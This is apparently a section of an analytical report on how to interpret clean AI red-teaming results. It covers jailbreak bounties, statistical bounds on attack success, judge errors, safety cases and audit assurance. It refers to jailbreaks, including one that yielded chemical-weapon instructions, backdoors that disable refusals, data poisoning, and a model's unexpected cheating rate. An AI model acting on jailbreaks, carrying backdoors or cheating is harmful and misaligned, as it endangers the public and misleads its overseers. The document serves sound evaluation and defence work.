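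Red teams thus miss new combinations of known methods mostly because their budgets are limited, and that limit is shrinking. Less familiar ideas are harder to budget for, because nobody can say in advance how much searching they will take. A team can invent new attacks, but even with an unlimited budget it can't show that they include the one a future attacker will use, and it can't list every method that remains.

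A host could roughly estimate how inventive its testers are by giving the agents only attacks published before 2025, cutting off their internet access and counting how many later methods they rediscover. The result would probably overstate their inventiveness, since those methods may be in the models' training data, but it would still be more informative than a statement that the team had been creative.

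### What bug bounties and open competitions add

A host can also pay outsiders to look for attacks that its own team has missed. A bug bounty rewards people who report flaws, while an open competition gives many people the same targets and a deadline. Both bring in people with different habits and knowledge, which is hard to achieve by giving one team more hours.

Nasr and colleagues ran a competition alongside their automated tests. More than 500 people took part and together beat all 40 challenges, for $20,000 in prizes, or only $500 per challenge. On a selected subset, the participants collectively succeeded every time and the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, so the program alone would have missed some weaknesses. Because this compares a crowd with one program, it doesn't show that a typical participant was better than the program.

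The competition's rules encouraged people to keep going after their first success. The shortest successful attack on each challenge earned $200, and anyone could take the prize by finding a shorter one. A competition that pays only for the first success gives everyone else a reason to stop, so the host learns about one method when there may be many. Repeated finds of the same type of attack also help estimate how many types remain unseen.

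Bounties have more trouble attracting the right people. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but that participants must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement can bar them indefinitely from discussing their findings, even after the flaw is fixed, and may stop them from warning another company whose model has the same flaw. Some researchers refuse to sign. Someone with a valuable new jailbreak can post it online for attention or sell it to criminals, so the people who take part may not be the ones with the best methods.

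Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 has more open terms but pays nothing. Anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement, researchers may tell other affected companies, and they may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

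A bounty with no findings is therefore hard to interpret without its terms. A thousand hours from well-paid specialists who know how the safeguards work could be strong evidence, much stronger than the same hours from unpaid newcomers working on a narrow set of questions. The report should state who could take part, what they could earn, which findings counted and whether participants could publish them.

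Bounties have an advantage over exercises with an end date because they can stay open after the model's release. A year-round programme can receive a method invented six months after the red team has finished. The developer may then hear about it before much harm is done, provided that the inventor wants to report it and has somewhere to send it.

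## What a clean result shows about the attacks that were tried

Suppose an insurance company, Fernhill, has an AI assistant that answers customers' questions and looks up their policies. Before launch, four testers spend two weeks trying to make it reveal another customer's details. They make 600 attempts through the chat window, each with one prompt and one response. A language model judges the responses, and no attempt succeeds. The team did not test attacks on Fernhill's staff or suppliers, so the result provides no information about those. Even for prompts typed into the chat window, the assistant could fail more often than "0 out of 600" suggests.

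### The rule of three

Under the same assumptions as the formula for repeated attempts, the chance that all 600 attempts fail is (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰, where p is the chance that any one of them succeeds. If p were 1%, a clean result would be very surprising, with a chance of only 0.2%. If p were 0.1%, the chance would be 55%, so a clean result would be no surprise at all. Statisticians often draw the line at a chance of 5%, which means solving:

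(1 − p)⁶⁰⁰ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives 600 × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3 ÷ 600, or 0.5%. The same steps give an upper bound of about 3/n for any number of attempts n, which is why statisticians call this the rule of three.

Fernhill can therefore be 95% confident that attempts like these succeed no more than 0.5% of the time. But at a rate of 0.5%, 10,000 similar attempts would produce about 50 successes, each of which could expose a customer's details. The true rate could also be far lower, or zero, and the team can't tell which from this exercise. To bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 attempts without a success. Four people could not make that many in two weeks, though software could.

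The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If many companies calculated a bound this way, no more than about 5% of them would get a bound below their true rate. The 95% is not the probability that Fernhill's own rate is below 0.5%. That probability would also depend on what Fernhill had reason to believe before the test.

The bound also applies only to the 600 attempts as a group. If the team divided them equally among six kinds of information, such as addresses and medical claims, it made 100 attempts at each, and the bound for medical claims alone is 3%.

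### Why 600 attempts may count for less

The rule of three works well for a random sample, such as light bulbs picked blindly from a warehouse, but red teamers choose prompts they expect to work. If they choose well, their attempts are more likely to succeed than a typical attacker's, and 0.5% is a cautious figure. If all four testers overlook the same approach, the figure could be much too low, and another 600 attempts by the same people might not help.

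The team's attempts also build on one another. The 600 prompts might be 20 ideas, each reworded 30 times. If all the versions of an idea tend to fail together, the team has in effect run about 20 tests, and the bound is close to 15%. A report that gives the number of distinct ideas as well as the number of attempts lets readers calculate both bounds. The team may also have improved during the two weeks, so its average over that time would be a poor guide to what it would have achieved in a third week.

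Real attackers may also try different things from the testers. Suppose that 60 of the 600 prompts were in languages other than English. The bound for those prompts alone is 5%, which is the figure that matters if most attackers don't write in English. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this mismatch by giving more weight to the inputs that a test under-represents. The correction requires the tester to know how much more or less common each input will be in real use than in the test. A company may have a good idea of this for its ordinary customers, but rarely for attackers.

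### What an attack success rate estimates

Fernhill's 0.5% is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a rate of. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the threat model should specify this, along with how often attackers pursue each goal. Such a threat model defines a true attack success probability, which the observed rate estimates. A team that changes the goals or the number of tries is estimating a different quantity, even if it gives the result the same name.

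They set two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison of two rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the underlying quantities be worth comparing. A medical researcher would not call a new drug better because more patients survive two years on it than survive three years on the old one. The second, measurement validity, requires that each observed rate be a good measure of its underlying quantity.

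A 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues fails the first condition. They reported a success rate of 89% for their jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. But their method generated 392 responses to each harmful request and kept the most promising, while the older method generated only one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the extra tries could explain much of the gap.

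Chouldechova and colleagues ran an experiment to separate the effect of extra tries from the effect of the model's settings. They sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 different settings and collected 49 responses to each request under each setting. The settings included temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. About 20% of individual responses succeeded under almost every setting, except at the highest temperatures. But when they counted a request as successful if any of its 49 responses worked, the success rate rose with temperature.

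At higher temperatures, the average chance of success barely changed, but many requests became less likely to work, while others that had practically never worked began to work occasionally. Occasional successes hardly affect the average, but one is enough for an attacker who has 49 tries.

In a further test, they took 160 requests from a study comparing 17 jailbreak methods and sent them to the smaller Llama 2 model without any jailbreak. With 50 responses per request at a high temperature, 83% of the requests worked at least once. In the original study, the best jailbreak reached 88% on this model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so their percentages are not strictly comparable, but simply repeating the requests did about as well as most sophisticated methods.

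Many of those 160 requests were also not very harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one where any answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy. The original study had reported its highest success rates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this category, so those rates are weak evidence of whether either model was unsafe.

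Fernhill's team sent each prompt once, but a real attacker can send the same prompt again. If the true success rate for a single try were 0.5%, the formula for repeated attempts would put the average chance that a prompt works at least once in 50 tries at up to 22%. It would be lower if some prompts were much more likely to work than others. Fernhill could settle much of this with little effort by having software resend all 600 prompts.

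### Errors by the judge

A judge can miss real successes and can also mistake failures for successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show how both errors change the rate that a team can expect to observe:

observed rate = (share of successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

In their example, attackers succeed 50% of the time against each of two systems, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each. On the first system, the judge catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 30% of failed ones, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. The second system looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

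They also cite a real case in which changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. With a rule-based judge, the measured success rate of a jailbreak was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a judge based on ChatGPT, the rates were 64% and 36%.

Fernhill's judge flagged nothing, so the only errors it could have made are missed leaks. If the judge catches half of all leaks, the upper bound doubles from 0.5% to 1%. High overall accuracy wouldn't be much reassurance, because if 0.5% of the responses leaked customer details, a judge that called every response safe would be 99.5% accurate.

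Planting known leaks, which a team might do to check for a tampered judge, also lets the team estimate how often the judge misses leaks. If the judge catches all 30 planted leaks, the rule of three implies that it misses at most about 10% of similar leaks, and the bound on successful attacks rises only slightly, to about 0.56%. The planted leaks should be as hard to spot as real ones might be, such as an address hidden in a poem. The calculation depends on both bounds being right, so Fernhill's overall confidence is a little lower than 95%.

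### How many techniques remain to be found

Suppose the same four testers had earlier attacked a prototype of the assistant and succeeded 40 times, and 12 of those successes each used a technique that none of the others used. A method called Good-Turing estimation puts the chance that their next success would use a new technique at 12 ÷ 40, or 30%.

To see why, we can remove one of the 40 successful attacks at random and check whether its technique appears among the other 39. Twelve of the 40 used a technique that appeared only once, so there is a 30% chance that it does not. The next successful attack has about the same chance of using a technique that is new to the team. If every technique had appeared several times, the estimate would be zero, and the team would have some reason to think it was running out of new techniques to find.

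*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this idea to fuzzing, in which software feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to a program to try to make it crash. It borrows its statistics from ecologists, who use the number of species they have seen only once or twice to estimate how many they have missed. In one example, a fuzzer tried 63.6 million inputs on an image library in 12 hours and found 447 paths through the program that only one input had taken, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 such paths remained, and the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. No input had crashed the program. Because a first crash would also count as something new, the chance that the next input would cause one could be no higher than the chance of finding a new path.

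Forty successful attacks are a tiny sample by comparison. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes an upper bound on the error of a Good-Turing estimate. For 40 observations at 95% confidence, the bound is about 83 percentage points, which is too wide to rule out any value. Lowering it to 5 points would take more than 10,000 successes. The actual error is usually much smaller than the bound, but 30% is still a rough figure. The estimate also depends on how finely the team divides its techniques. If the testers decided that the 12 one-off techniques were all versions of role-playing, it would drop to zero.

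Even a perfect estimate would cover only what the same team would eventually find by working in the same way. The 30% is the chance that these four people's next success is new to them. It does not cover attacks in a language none of them speaks, however long they continue. Böhme makes the same point about fuzzers, whose statistics apply only to the inputs a particular fuzzer can generate. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the remaining risk as the chance of a discovery by an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a tool that is no more efficient, which leaves out the better-equipped attackers a host may fear most.

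The method also assumes that the next attack comes from the same process as the earlier ones, but people change their attacks as they learn. Many fuzzers learn too, by building on inputs that produced interesting results. Böhme found that the estimates still worked reasonably well for one such fuzzer. But *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites later work in which existing methods significantly underestimated the risk of undiscovered bugs.

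A team that recalculates its estimate every day and stops as soon as the number looks good may have stopped on a lucky day. Li and colleagues developed an upper bound that remains valid no matter when the team stops. The method is like a gambler repeatedly betting that new kinds of failure have become rare, where only a large profit counts as enough evidence to stop testing.

They tried it on nearly 5,000 recorded sessions of AI coding agents, with the failures sorted into 538 categories. Testing needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the next one had less than a 10% chance of containing a new kind of failure. Using an AI judge, with ground-truth labels for only some sessions, cut the labels needed to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. These were ordinary coding sessions, and attackers would look for failures much more actively than the users did. The bound also treats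 all failures alike, so it can't rule out a very rare failure that does enormous harm.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

A count of successes doesn't show how close each failed attempt came to working. One of Fernhill's prompts that works once in a hundred tries can fail on its only try and be counted the same as a prompt that never works. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the difference between such prompts to predict failures that a small test hasn't yet produced.

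The method first estimates each prompt's chance of producing the harmful behaviour. It then takes the ten prompts with the highest chances and plots how the chance rises as prompts become rarer. After a mathematical transformation, these points often lie close to a straight line, which can be extended to forecast the chance for prompts too rare to appear in the test.

Suppose that Fernhill resends its prompts thousands of times and finds that the worst prompt in 60 works 0.1% of the time, while the worst in 600 works 1% of the time. The natural logarithms of these chances are about −6.9 and −4.6, so making the prompt ten times rarer has shrunk the logarithm to two thirds of its size. The straight line assumes that this continues:

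| Worst prompt in | Chance that it works |
|---|---|
| 60 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 600 | 1% (measured) |
| 6,000 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 60,000 | 13% (forecast) |

If the other prompts fit the same pattern, sending each of the 600 once would still produce a clean result about 95% of the time. But an attacker who tried 60,000 similar prompts would probably find one that works about one in every eight times it is sent.

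Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Claude models, using prompts another model had written to obtain information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the prompt-set sizes they tried, 72% were that close and 34% were too low. A simpler method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous errors because they give developers false confidence.

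A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean 0.1% or 10%. Most of these tests also measured the chance of one exact harmful answer, which is quick to calculate but leaves out answers that give the same information in other words. A smaller test instead checked sampled answers for a revealing keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

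Later tests have had mixed results. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts from a related method, using 7,725 prompts split at random into a test set and a simulated deployment. But the prompts were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. Almost every request would have had paraphrases in both sets, so the forecasts were barely tested on new requests.

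*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gave the original method a harder test. It used real prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast how likely a model was to begin its response with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the true value was 5 to 246 times higher.

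These forecasts relied on only 44 prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues ever used, and picking each model's worst deployment size makes the errors look larger. With 5,000 prompts, the average forecast was too high for four of the five measures that Schwarzer and Niekum examined. Still, the small tests show how the method can fail. A kind of prompt that makes up 0.3% of real use will usually be missing from a sample of 44 but present in a sample of 900. If those prompts are much more dangerous than the rest, a line fitted to the other prompts won't predict that danger.

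Developers can avoid some of this problem by testing on a large sample of what people actually ask. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next response, and counted how often it misbehaved. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. When the rate of a behaviour changed substantially, they predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. For the same behaviours, predictions based on prompts that OpenAI had chosen because they had caused trouble before were correct only 54% of the time.

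Even so, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming no change from the previous model. In the worst case, OpenAI predicted that one kind of cheating would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 responses, but it occurred 35.2 times. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product.

Past conversations are a better guide to customers than to attackers, who can change their approach when the assistant refuses. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt, and assumed that the test prompts and the later prompts came from the same source. Fernhill could use their method to estimate what would happen if someone sent 60,000 prompts like its team's 600, but not what would happen if someone read the first 600 refusals and then tried something else.

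## How an untested threat class limits the overall conclusion

A red team that tested only jailbreaks can report that none of them worked, but a customer or regulator usually wants to know whether the whole system is secure. How well the jailbreak result supports that broader conclusion depends on the threat classes the red team did not test. If one of them is serious enough, more testing of everything else hardly changes the overall conclusion.

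### Why a clean result may leave the odds unchanged

Suppose a chatbot comes through a jailbreak exercise with a clean result, and nobody examined its supply chain. Call a system "open" to a threat class if an attack of that kind could cause serious harm in the next year. Before the exercise, a well-informed reader thought there was a 20% chance that this chatbot was open to supply-chain attacks. The argument for keeping that figure has four premises:

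1. A system is secure overall only if it isn't open to any threat class.
2. A test result is evidence about a threat class only if being open to that class changes how likely the result is.
3. Being open to supply-chain attacks doesn't change how likely a jailbreak exercise is to have a clean result.
4. The reader has no other new evidence about the supply chain.

If all four are true, the chance is still 20%, so the reader can be at most 80% confident that the chatbot is secure overall, even after a million failed jailbreaks.

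To see why, imagine 1,000 such chatbots, of which 200 are vulnerable to supply-chain attacks. If 70% of each group get a clean result, 140 vulnerable chatbots and 560 others do. The vulnerable ones make up 140 of the 700 with clean results, or 20%, the same share as before testing.

The general calculation uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it's false. A chance of 20% is odds of 0.25. A clean result changes the odds by a factor called the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of that result if the system is open to the class, divided by the chance of it if the system is not:

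new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If the two chances are equal, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 0.25. Most of the disagreement is about whether they are equal.

### What a careful organisation's result is worth

If a company's chatbot withstands a serious jailbreak exercise, the result probably isn't luck. The company may have hired good people and given them time, and those people may also check the software packages it installs. A clean result would then be slightly less likely from a company that neglects its supply chain than from one that doesn't. If the likelihood ratio is 0.9, the odds of a neglected supply chain fall from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, and the probability falls from 20% to 0.225 ÷ 1.225, or about 18%.

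Even fairly generous assumptions give a ratio of only about 0.9. Suppose that half of all companies are careful, that 15% of the careful ones and 25% of the careless ones are vulnerable to supply-chain attacks, and that careful companies are twice as likely to get a clean result. Before testing, a company has a 20% chance of being vulnerable. After a clean result, there is a two-thirds chance that it is careful, so the chance that it is vulnerable is two thirds of 15% plus one third of 25%, or about 18%.

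More clean results from jailbreak exercises would soon stop lowering the chance that the system is open to supply-chain attacks. Even if they proved that the company was careful, the chance would fall only to 15%, because some careful companies have systems that are open to these attacks too. To bring it down to 5%, a clean result would have to be nearly five times as likely from a system that isn't open to supply-chain attacks as from one that is. It's hard to see how a jailbreak exercise could provide that much evidence about software packages.

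*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of the leading AI companies, gives the objection some support. It treats knowledge of how a company makes decisions as a guide to how far to trust the company's other information. But it also warns that a company can protect its public product well while leaving its training systems and model weights comparatively exposed, and it notes that at least two leading AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen.

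A clean result in one threat class could even slightly raise the probability of a problem in another. If a company spends nearly all of its security budget on preventing jailbreaks, its supply chain may be less secure than average, and the likelihood ratio would be above 1. An auditor who wants to know whether the company is careful would learn more from staff interviews and incident records than from failed jailbreak attempts.

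### Adding up the classes

The chance that a system is open to at least one threat class can't be greater than the sum of the chances for each class. The sum needs a row for anything not on the list, because otherwise it silently treats unlisted attacks as impossible. The table shows what happens to the total after two different improvements, using invented upper bounds:

| Threat class | Upper bound | After more jailbreak testing | After a supply-chain audit |
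|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (tested) | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Patient attackers | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Supply-chain compromise | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Anything else | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Total, at most | 47% | 46% | 37% |

Halving the bound for jailbreaks might take twice as many failed attempts and would lower the total by one percentage point. Even proving that jailbreaks were impossible would leave the total at 45%. A supply-chain audit that halved the largest bound would lower the total by ten points.

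The 47% total is deliberately pessimistic because it double-counts a system open to two classes. If the classes were independent and the bounds were exact, the chance of being open to at least one would be 1 − (0.98 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.85), or about 40%. A reader who knows nothing about how the classes overlap should use 47%.

The rows also differ in how well evidence supports them. Jailbreak testing can supply data for the 2%, although a rate per attempt, like the 0.5% for Fernhill's assistant, needs converting first. The other figures are mostly judgement. The "anything else" row is the hardest to defend because a host could put almost any number there. A host could start by checking how often past victims of serious attacks had left the attacker's route out of their threat models.

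### Evidence that can lower the other bounds

Evidence from outside the exercise also enters the calculation through its likelihood ratio. Suppose that a supply-chain audit finds a problem in 60% of the systems that have one and wrongly reports a problem in 5% of the others. An audit that finds nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.40 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.42. It lowers the chance of a problem from 20% to just under 10%, which is roughly the improvement in the table. Although this audit misses 40% of problems, it is far more useful here than an excellent test of a different threat class.

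Other kinds of evidence vary a lot in strength. Access logs that cover the whole period in question are better evidence about patient attackers than incident records. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors compare a model's statistical signature with that of the public version, to confirm that the company deployed the model they examined. This comparison would do little to reveal a backdoor, because both copies could contain the same one.

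A shared defence can also justify applying test results to a threat class that nobody tested. Suppose a bank's database returns only the logged-in customer's records, whatever the bank's chatbot requests. If testers attack that rule directly and it holds, the result is good evidence about jailbreaks typed into the chat window. It is also evidence about hidden instructions in a document and about a backdoor in the model, because in each case the chatbot would have to get the records from the same database.

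This works only if every attack in the untested class has to get past the defence, and if the attacker can't switch it off or send it something much harder than the testers did. The database rule wouldn't stop a thief with an administrator's password or a compromise of the database software. Similarly, filters on a model's answers may catch dangerous ones however the user obtained them, but Brundage and colleagues point out that someone who steals the model's weights can run the model without the filters.

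### Where a safety case assumes completeness

A developer can combine a clean result with other evidence in a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case, a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The developer can argue that the model isn't capable of causing the harm (an inability case), or accept that it is capable and argue that safeguards keep the risk low enough (a control case). Red teaming of safeguards mostly supports control cases.

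A safety case divides one large claim into smaller ones until each can be supported with evidence. The developer must also claim that these smaller claims cover every relevant threat. Omitting a relevant threat class makes that claim false, and testing the listed threats, however well, does not show that the list is complete.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a control case for an imaginary AI assistant that could otherwise help people cause large-scale harm. The attackers it considers are novices, each working alone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer hires red teamers who are better than novices at evading safeguards, pays them for successful attacks, and measures how long they take to get answers to a set of harmful requests. A separate team tests how long it takes to get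 a new account after a ban, and the developer adds that time to the total.

The developer then estimates the yearly harm by multiplying the number of serious attempts per year by the average chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. Safeguards lower the chance of success by using up the attacker's time. For example, a novice who makes 3 requests a day needs 10 days for 30 requests. If evading the safeguards takes another 20 days, the novice has the same chance of success on day 30 as on day 10 without safeguards. Many novices would have given up by then. The developer subtracts the harm that would have happened without the assistant, and the result has to stay below a set threshold.

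The completeness claim, C1, sits directly below the top-level claim that the assistant's added risk is acceptable. C1 states that the assistant could raise the risk above the threshold only through novices following one particular route to harm. It therefore rules out risk above the threshold from everyone the red team did not imitate, including trained scientists, well-funded groups, states, and novices who take a different route. The only evidence listed for it is an expert assessment of tests of the model's dangerous capabilities. Anthropic makes a comparable claim explicitly when it says its threat modelling is sufficient.

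Summing the risk over classes also reveals a gap in C1. The full version of the claim rules out only other routes that could each raise the risk above the threshold on its own. If the novices' route contributes 80% of the permitted risk and two other routes contribute 15% each, none of them exceeds the threshold, but together they come to 110%. A summary early in the paper gives a stronger version, that the assistant can't pose any other risk of the relevant kind. A developer using this template should keep the stronger wording or set aside part of the permitted risk for everything outside the main route.

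Elsewhere, the safety case uses arguments about motive instead of tests. Clymer and colleagues dismiss data poisoning, arguing that nobody who might poison a model would plausibly want to help novices develop pathogens. They also assume that no outsider is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. Red teamers can't legally try some strategies for evading bans, so experts adjust the estimate to account for them.

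The motive argument is reasonable for an attacker who plans the whole crime, but it is weaker if different people carry out different parts. Someone could plant a backdoor that switches off a model's refusals and sell the trigger without caring how buyers use it. A thief could publish a model's weights for attention. Novices who couldn't poison or steal a model themselves could then use the trigger or the weights.

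Clymer and colleagues call the risk model in their example a toy with highly uncertain inputs. They write that this kind of case is hard to make when there are many routes to harm or when a few answers are enough to cause it. The example also makes its assumptions easy to find. A critic who thinks that trained scientists are the real danger can ask for better evidence for C1, which is much harder to do when a report's only claim is that red teaming found no universal jailbreak.

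### Whether anyone could prove the conclusion wrong

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, questions whether evidence can settle such disputes at all. He argues that one successful attack refutes a developer's claim that a safeguard is sufficient, but nothing can refute an expert's claim that a safeguard is necessary. Refuting the expert's claim would require a system that lacks the safeguard and is known to be secure, and observing a system, even as attacks on it fail, can't prove that it is secure.

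Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for 15 years without trouble. Anyone who believes longer passwords are necessary can reply that the break-in hasn't happened yet.

A red team exercise can falsify the claim that a system's safeguards are sufficient, but only for the attacks in its threat model, so the common summary that security claims can't be falsified is too broad. Herley describes an attacker who "steps outside" the threat model and causes harm even though the system meets every goal its designers set. If nobody tests an omitted threat class, a criminal may be the first to show that the safeguards are insufficient.

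Herley's argument counts equally against critics of red teaming. A critic can always say that a system is insecure because the team skipped some threat class, and no evidence can prove the critic wrong. New attacks add items to the list of things to test, and nothing removes them. He cites a calculation that following the usual password advice for 100 accounts requires remembering about as much random information as the first 1,362 places of pi. A host that had to test every threat class anyone could name would have an equally impossible list.

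One reply, from a reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), is that security is a matter of degree, so people can say how secure one thing is relative to another even if nothing is simply "secure". Herley had already answered that a claim of improvement is also unfalsifiable unless someone says what result would count against it. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks, so equal outcomes on calm voyages don't show that lifeboats are useless.

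Mathematical proofs have the same problem, because every proof about security starts from assumptions about attackers. If a proof underestimates what attackers can do, a successful attack will eventually reveal the mistake, but if it overestimates them, nothing will, and the defender may keep protection that nobody needs.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) is more hopeful. It draws on the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos to argue that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as theories do in science and mathematics, with each successful attack leading to a better claim. This describes well how developers improve their safeguards against jailbreaks, where they see new counterexamples every week. It is less useful for a threat class omitted from testing, which may produce no counterexamples until a real attack succeeds.

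Herley's remedy is to state the conditions that would prove a claim wrong. "Our chatbot is secure" has no such conditions, while "In the next 12 months, nobody using the public chat window will obtain another customer's records" has a deadline and an observable outcome. The second claim also clearly covers only the chat window, so it won't mislead anyone about the supply chain.

A reader who only wants to choose between two suppliers doesn't need proof, because the likelihood calculation works with much weaker evidence. But where nobody has data, the 10%, 15% and 20% in the table are judgements about which assumptions are plausible, and Herley is right that people can disagree about them indefinitely.

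### What auditors do when evidence is missing

Financial auditors must judge a whole company after checking only part of it, so they have standard ways to say how much they know. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for checking information other than past accounts, distinguishes between reasonable and limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low and states the conclusion positively, for example that a company's emissions report follows the rules. Limited assurance requires less work, and the practitioner says only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the emissions report is wrong. The practitioner's own report must also state that this assurance is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance. ICAEW's *limited assurance vs reasonable assurance* explains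 that even reasonable assurance isn't a guarantee, because the risk of error is never zero.

A clean result has the form of limited assurance, because the red team reports that it looked and found nothing. Readers often mistake it for positive assurance. The IAASB allows separate conclusions about different aspects of a subject, each at its own level of assurance, so one report can contain both forms. A team could therefore give a fairly strong conclusion about jailbreaks and a much weaker one about the supply chain, if it did enough work on both.

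Auditors use a different distinction when they can't get the evidence they need. Under IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), the Irish version of the international rules, the type of opinion depends on how much of the accounts the missing evidence could affect. If the possible errors are material (large enough to matter) but not pervasive, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts "except for the possible effects" of the gap. If they could be pervasive, for example by affecting a substantial proportion of the accounts, the auditor gives a disclaimer, declining to express any opinion.

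The standard illustrates both with a business that the auditor couldn't examine. In one example, the client has invested in a foreign company, and the auditor gives a qualified opinion after judging that any errors wouldn't be pervasive. In the other, a joint venture makes up over 90% of the client's net assets, so the auditor gives a disclaimer of opinion.

By that reasoning, the jailbreak exercise in the table would call for a disclaimer on overall security, because the untested classes account for 45 of the 47 percentage points. If the host had used other evidence to reduce them to 1% each, a qualified conclusion might be fair. The untested classes would still contribute more than the tested one, but the total would be at most 5%.

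Under the auditing rules, being unable to carry out one procedure doesn't necessarily limit the audit if another procedure provides enough evidence. Similarly, a red team that can't attack a supplier might not need to qualify its conclusion if the host has a thorough audit of that supplier.

One audit rule transfers badly to AI red teaming. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole is not allowed to approve individual items in the same report, because the approval would contradict the disclaimer. A red team that followed this rule would have to withhold its conclusion about jailbreaks, which is its most useful finding. It would do better not to set out to give an opinion on overall security, and to present its result as a conclusion about jailbreaks alone.

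Financial audits and red teaming also differ in what they examine. A balance sheet lists the company's assets on one date, so an auditor can calculate that a joint venture makes up 90% of them. There is no comparable list of ways to attack an AI system, and the 96% above depends on invented numbers. Accounts also describe a period that has ended, while a security claim is about future attackers, who can read the report and choose an untested route.

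Brundage and colleagues adapt the auditors' approach with four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident an audit of a leading AI company can be:

| Level | Typical length | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample |
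| AAL-3, high | Several years | Compromised hardware supply chains |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

In Brundage and colleagues' example of an AAL-1 conclusion, auditors who tested a model through its API for three weeks write that "we found no evidence" of reliable help with new kinds of cyberattack. An audit at this level might cost $300,000 to $600,000, and one at AAL-3 or AAL-4 might cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable, expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 still needed research.

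The levels are useful because they tie confidence to the access and time auditors had. A red team with three weeks and a chat window can't claim the confidence of auditors who spent months reading internal records. But a level doesn't measure coverage. An AAL-2 audit may sample several systems and still miss one. Even at AAL-4, completely new methods could escape detection, so the "anything else" row in the sum is never zero.

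The reason for an omission can also be evidence. Financial auditors must ask a client's management to remove any restriction on the audit that would probably lead to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer. If management refuses, the auditors normally have to tell those who oversee management, and they may have to resign if the missing evidence could have pervasive effects. IAASA notes that such a restriction may also affect the auditors' assessment of fraud risk. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without good reason.

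The size of such an inference depends on the likelihood ratio. Suppose a company with a neglected supply chain is twice as likely as other companies to refuse an inspection. A refusal then doubles the odds from 0.25 to 0.5, raising the chance that the company is open to supply-chain attacks from 20% to 33%. If the red team skipped the supply chain because it ran out of time or the law didn't allow the attack, the reader has no such reason to raise the estimate above 20%.

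## What standards require and published reports disclose

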